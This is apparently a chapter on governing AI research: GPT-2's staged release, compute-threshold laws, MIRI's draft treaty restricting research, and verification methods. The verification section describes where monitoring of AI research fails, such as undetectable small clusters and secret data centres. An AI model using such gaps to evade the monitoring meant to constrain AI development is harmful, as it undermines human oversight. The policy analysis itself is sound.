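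This affected one model, but for nine months outside researchers could not check OpenAI's claims about the full version. During that time, OpenAI worked with outside groups that studied how convincing people found the text and whether extremists could use it, and it built a program to detect the model's output. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The delay may have had little to do with that, because GPT-2 was weak by later standards and there may not have been much misuse to prevent. The delay was also only partly effective, because OpenAI had published enough about the method for others to repeat it. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University released their own version of the full model, which they said took about $50,000 of computing to train.

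A developer can describe a trained model without releasing its weights. This is more useful for a system close to a danger threshold than it was for GPT-2, especially because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Others can implement a general method from its description, so withholding the code delays them only for as long as a competent team takes to rewrite it.

A delay is useful only if somebody does something with it. Each stage of the GPT-2 release had a purpose, even if the danger turned out to be small. A team that just waits six months doesn't help defenders, because they don't know what to prepare for. The team would do more good by showing the result privately to people who can test it.

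### Legal duties tied to compute

The main AI laws cover large models and have little effect on most research. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold or apply the same rules to a smaller model that it considers equally capable.

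The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and it generally exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market. A university that invents a training method and publishes a paper therefore has no duties under the Act, however important the method is, but a company that sells a large model trained with that method does.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties, publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents to the state, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers.

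These duties cost little for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. There is little evidence yet that the laws prevent harm, partly because they are new. The laws handle the base-rate problem well, because only a few developers train models this large and nobody has to search through thousands of papers to find them.

Laws that use compute thresholds have a weakness because compute is an imperfect measure of capability. They don't cover the research that reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. By one estimate, that compute falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now will take 10²⁴ in about two years, which is well below the threshold.

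### A draft agreement to restrict research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, has written a detailed proposal that does cover research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people can do it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first Executive Council. A technical body under the council would run inspections and update the rules.

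The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

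Eight H100s running at about 40% of top speed perform roughly 10²³ operations a year, a figure that makes these limits easier to compare with existing law.

| Rule | Limit (FLOP) | Time to reach it on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, monitoring | 10²² | 5 weeks |
| Draft agreement, ban on further training | 10²³ | 1 year |
| Draft agreement, ban on any training | 10²⁴ | 10 years |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 100 years |
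| California | 10²⁶ | 1,000 years |

The ban would have stopped the training of many models that people already use, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep running existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

Scher and colleagues argue that limits on compute would not stay effective without limits on research. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, an agreement that begins by monitoring clusters of 16 chips would have to monitor single chips after about two and a half years. A sudden improvement could come with less warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A method unrelated to deep learning might need much less compute from the start.

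The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose systems significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper to develop
- ways to train models across scattered computers or to evade the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would class each restricted activity as either controlled or banned. Researchers could do controlled work under monitoring. Countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robots for specific tasks would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

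Capability teams at frontier developers would have to stop most of their work, while most applied researchers could continue theirs. Whether researchers could keep working on general methods would depend on how officials interpreted words such as "significantly". The technical body could change the categories, but the council could veto its changes, so the United States and China would have the final say over what scientists in every member country could study.

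Small changes in wording would greatly change which research is restricted. *Article VIII*, a version of the same rules on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts any improvement in the methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable or efficient. It also restricts research into all AI paradigms beyond machine learning, with no exception for applications. A logician working on automated reasoning might need permission under this version but not the other.

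The officials would also face the base-rate problem, and the people they wrongly flagged would suffer much worse consequences. A committee determined not to miss the next Transformer would have to restrict a lot of harmless work.

Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that the restrictions may have to be somewhat broad within AI, though they hope the damage elsewhere will be negligible. They also accept that people would lose useful AI capabilities and that governments could abuse some of the monitoring powers. The version of *Article IX* on the book's website would let inspectors monitor the whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research. The November 2025 draft keeps only the monitoring of their employment.

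They point to precedents for such controls. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody produces it. Until 1996, the US government controlled the export of encryption as a kind of weapon. The encryption case is not very encouraging, because strong encryption spread anyway and became essential for ordinary business online.

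Their main defence is that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify all this. Someone who accepts that figure, and believes the agreement would greatly reduce it, should probably accept the drawbacks. The case is much weaker for someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller. The benefit also depends on whether the agreement would hold, and they acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

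The draft is out of date in one important respect. It focuses on training because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that just running existing models could do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that if models could automate much of that research, the agreement would also have to control how people used them, which would be more invasive. METR's findings at Anthropic in October 2026 suggest that this is now a real problem. An agreement signed today might have to restrict the use of models that many companies rely on.

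### Whether anyone could enforce it

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to give countries confidence that others are obeying such restrictions.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, review before publication |
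| Known chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what people use models for |
| Spread of the technology | 3 | Protecting capable models, algorithms and data from theft |

Some items on the list have good precedents. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. American nuclear power stations have had resident government inspectors since 1978. Other items are weaker. Polygraph tests are unreliable, and a competent cheat would sign a false declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no country has ever used this right.

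The small number of experts would help the inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could feasibly interview 5,000 people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many more know enough to run an experiment. As AI agents take over more of the research, the number of human experts also becomes a poorer guide to who could do it.

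Small experiments are the hardest to detect. About eight H100s were enough for around half of the innovations on Barnett's list, and Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". The agreement would allow clusters twice that size outside monitored facilities, so a team could legally own the necessary chips and do banned research on them.

Even after finding a method, the team would need many more chips to train a large model with it. Most of those chips would be in monitored facilities, where inspectors could check each training run for unfamiliar methods. The team might also not know whether its idea worked, since many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. A covert group would therefore probably have trouble going far on its own, unless it had a secret data centre. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

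Fear of prison would deter many people. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, even at 10% the agreement would not require monitoring of individual chips for about 25 years, rather than two and a half. Progress probably would not slow that much, because the remaining researchers would concentrate on the most promising ideas and could use AI agents to test them. Scher calls his guess speculative and is unsure how easy verification would be. The evidence comes from other fields, since no country has tried to verify a ban on AI research.

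### Whether one researcher's restraint matters

Without an agreement, each researcher has to decide alone. Many safety researchers have argued that they needn't worry about making AI more capable, because somebody else would soon publish the same result. In *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, calls this the best argument for not worrying, and estimates that withholding a result would probably delay it by about six months. He had dropped his own ambitious projects because of such worries, and always saw someone else soon do the same thing.

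Krueger mostly agreed with the argument but did not fully trust it. As far as he knew, nobody had examined the question systematically, and researchers who want to continue their work have a motive to believe that stopping would make no difference. His own experience is weak evidence, since people notice when someone publishes their abandoned idea and have less reason to notice when nobody does. GPT-2 is a clearer example because others reproduced it in six months, though they were copying a published design, which is much easier than discovering it independently.

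Even if the six-month estimate is right, publishing still brings the result forward by six months. In the example of a precaution that was going to be four months late, reaching the threshold six months later would have left enough time. The usual effect is much smaller, because a single paper rarely changes the pace of the whole field that much.

In early 2023, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on preference learning, guessed that if a tenth of researchers worked on safety without worrying about whether their work made AI more capable, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought even an extra tenth working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and compute limits what they can do. He called this a rough argument and said that people should look at the facts of each case.

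*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes a similar statement by Christiano and calls the reasoning dangerous. It argues that few people work at the frontier, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to others for a long time. It also argues that small accelerations add up if everyone excuses their own, and that a small early gain can have large effects later.

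The last of these claims is wrong for steady exponential growth. If capability doubles every D months and a result multiplies it by g, every later milestone arrives earlier by

D × log₂ g

With a doubling time of four months, a 1% improvement brings each milestone forward by less than two days, whether the milestone is one year away or ten. The gain is larger only if the result also speeds up later growth, for example by attracting investment. ChatGPT did attract investment, and it depended on Christiano's own line of research. He thought that much of the excitement came from the way OpenAI released it, and that safety researchers should object to that more than to research that makes products useful.

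The average of less than 1% is therefore little help in judging an exceptional result. It also describes safety researchers, whose work mostly isn't aimed at advancing capabilities. In 2023 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, asked a different group to stop until they understood what they were building: people who directly advance the frontier of AI capabilities for its own sake. He was not asking safety researchers to avoid every project that might advance capabilities as a side effect.

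In *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, OpenAI's chief executive called capability and alignment research "almost the same thing", since progress in each had helped the other. Preference learning is a good example. But it doesn't follow that every gain in capability makes systems safer, and Altman has a commercial interest in capability research.

When members of a capability team say "someone else would do it," they usually mean that a competitor would. Each team may be right about this, but the research would still slow down if they all stopped, so they have a reason to want common rules. Competition is a poor reason to do nothing in the meantime, because a researcher who can't prevent a result can still test what it does and warn the people who will have to deal with it.

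### Three decisions

**A medical image classifier.** A hospital team uses an existing method to train a network to find tumours in scans. The network can only label scans. The team should find nothing serious when it asks the three questions about narrow misuse, so it can follow the usual rules for medical research, without a delay or an outside review of extreme risks. Even the MIRI draft would not restrict this work.

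The decision would change if the team had built the classifier from a general-purpose model, because the team would then also have to check that model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards. If the team had invented a way of learning from very few scans that worked just as well on text or program code, it should treat this as a general method. If the software could identify patients from their scans, the team would have to think about who might want to trace them.

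A university group has an agent that uses a new exploration method to learn games in which rewards are rare, a weakness of the early Atari agents. The agent itself is harmless, but its exploration method might also work outside games. Reinforcement learning depends on what a model happens to try, so a better exploration method could help language models learn tasks at which they now never succeed.

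The group should look at what the method depends on. If it relies on the layout of a particular game's screen, normal publication is enough. If it works by returning the agent to a promising saved position, it could have wider uses, because software developers can also save and restore the state of a computer. In that case, a reasonable extra step is to test the method on small language models of several sizes, using programming problems that a computer can check. This would probably take a few weeks.

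If the method does no better than existing ones on those problems, the group should publish as usual. If it does much better and the advantage grows with model size, the group should show the result to an independent evaluator before publishing and agree on a short testing period. A promising score on more games would not justify this, since it would be weak evidence about language models.

**A training method for long-running software agents.** A small team finds a way to train agents to work on a program for much longer without losing track, and tests it on eight chips. This research deserves the most attention of the three because it improves an ability that frontier developers want and that matters for cyberattacks and for automating AI research. Some models have already reached thresholds for both.

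Given Barnett's findings, the team's use of only eight chips is not reassuring, and no current compute threshold would apply to the team. It should compare its method with the best existing one at several model sizes, then ask an outside evaluator to test whether the trained agents also get better at the steps of a cyberattack. Until it has answers, it should hold back the code and the details that others would need to reproduce the result. Setting a date to review this decision would keep a short delay from becoming permanent by default.

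The team could publish sooner if the advantage disappeared in larger models or if developers already used an equivalent method. The team may have to ask developers what they use, because outsiders often can't tell. It should wait longer if the method worked on a capable model whose weights anyone can download, since an attacker could then use it at once and no developer could intervene. If there were evidence that a rival was about to publish the same method, a long delay would be less useful and it would be more urgent to warn defenders early.

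If the same team worked at a frontier developer, holding back a paper would do little, because colleagues could apply the method to the company's largest model within days. The developer should treat the method as a major change to that model, repeating the tests for dangerous capabilities during training and strengthening security before the run begins. It could relax these precautions if the model still fell well short of the thresholds after serious attempts to elicit dangerous capabilities. That is unlikely for cybersecurity, where leading models have no margin left below the thresholds.
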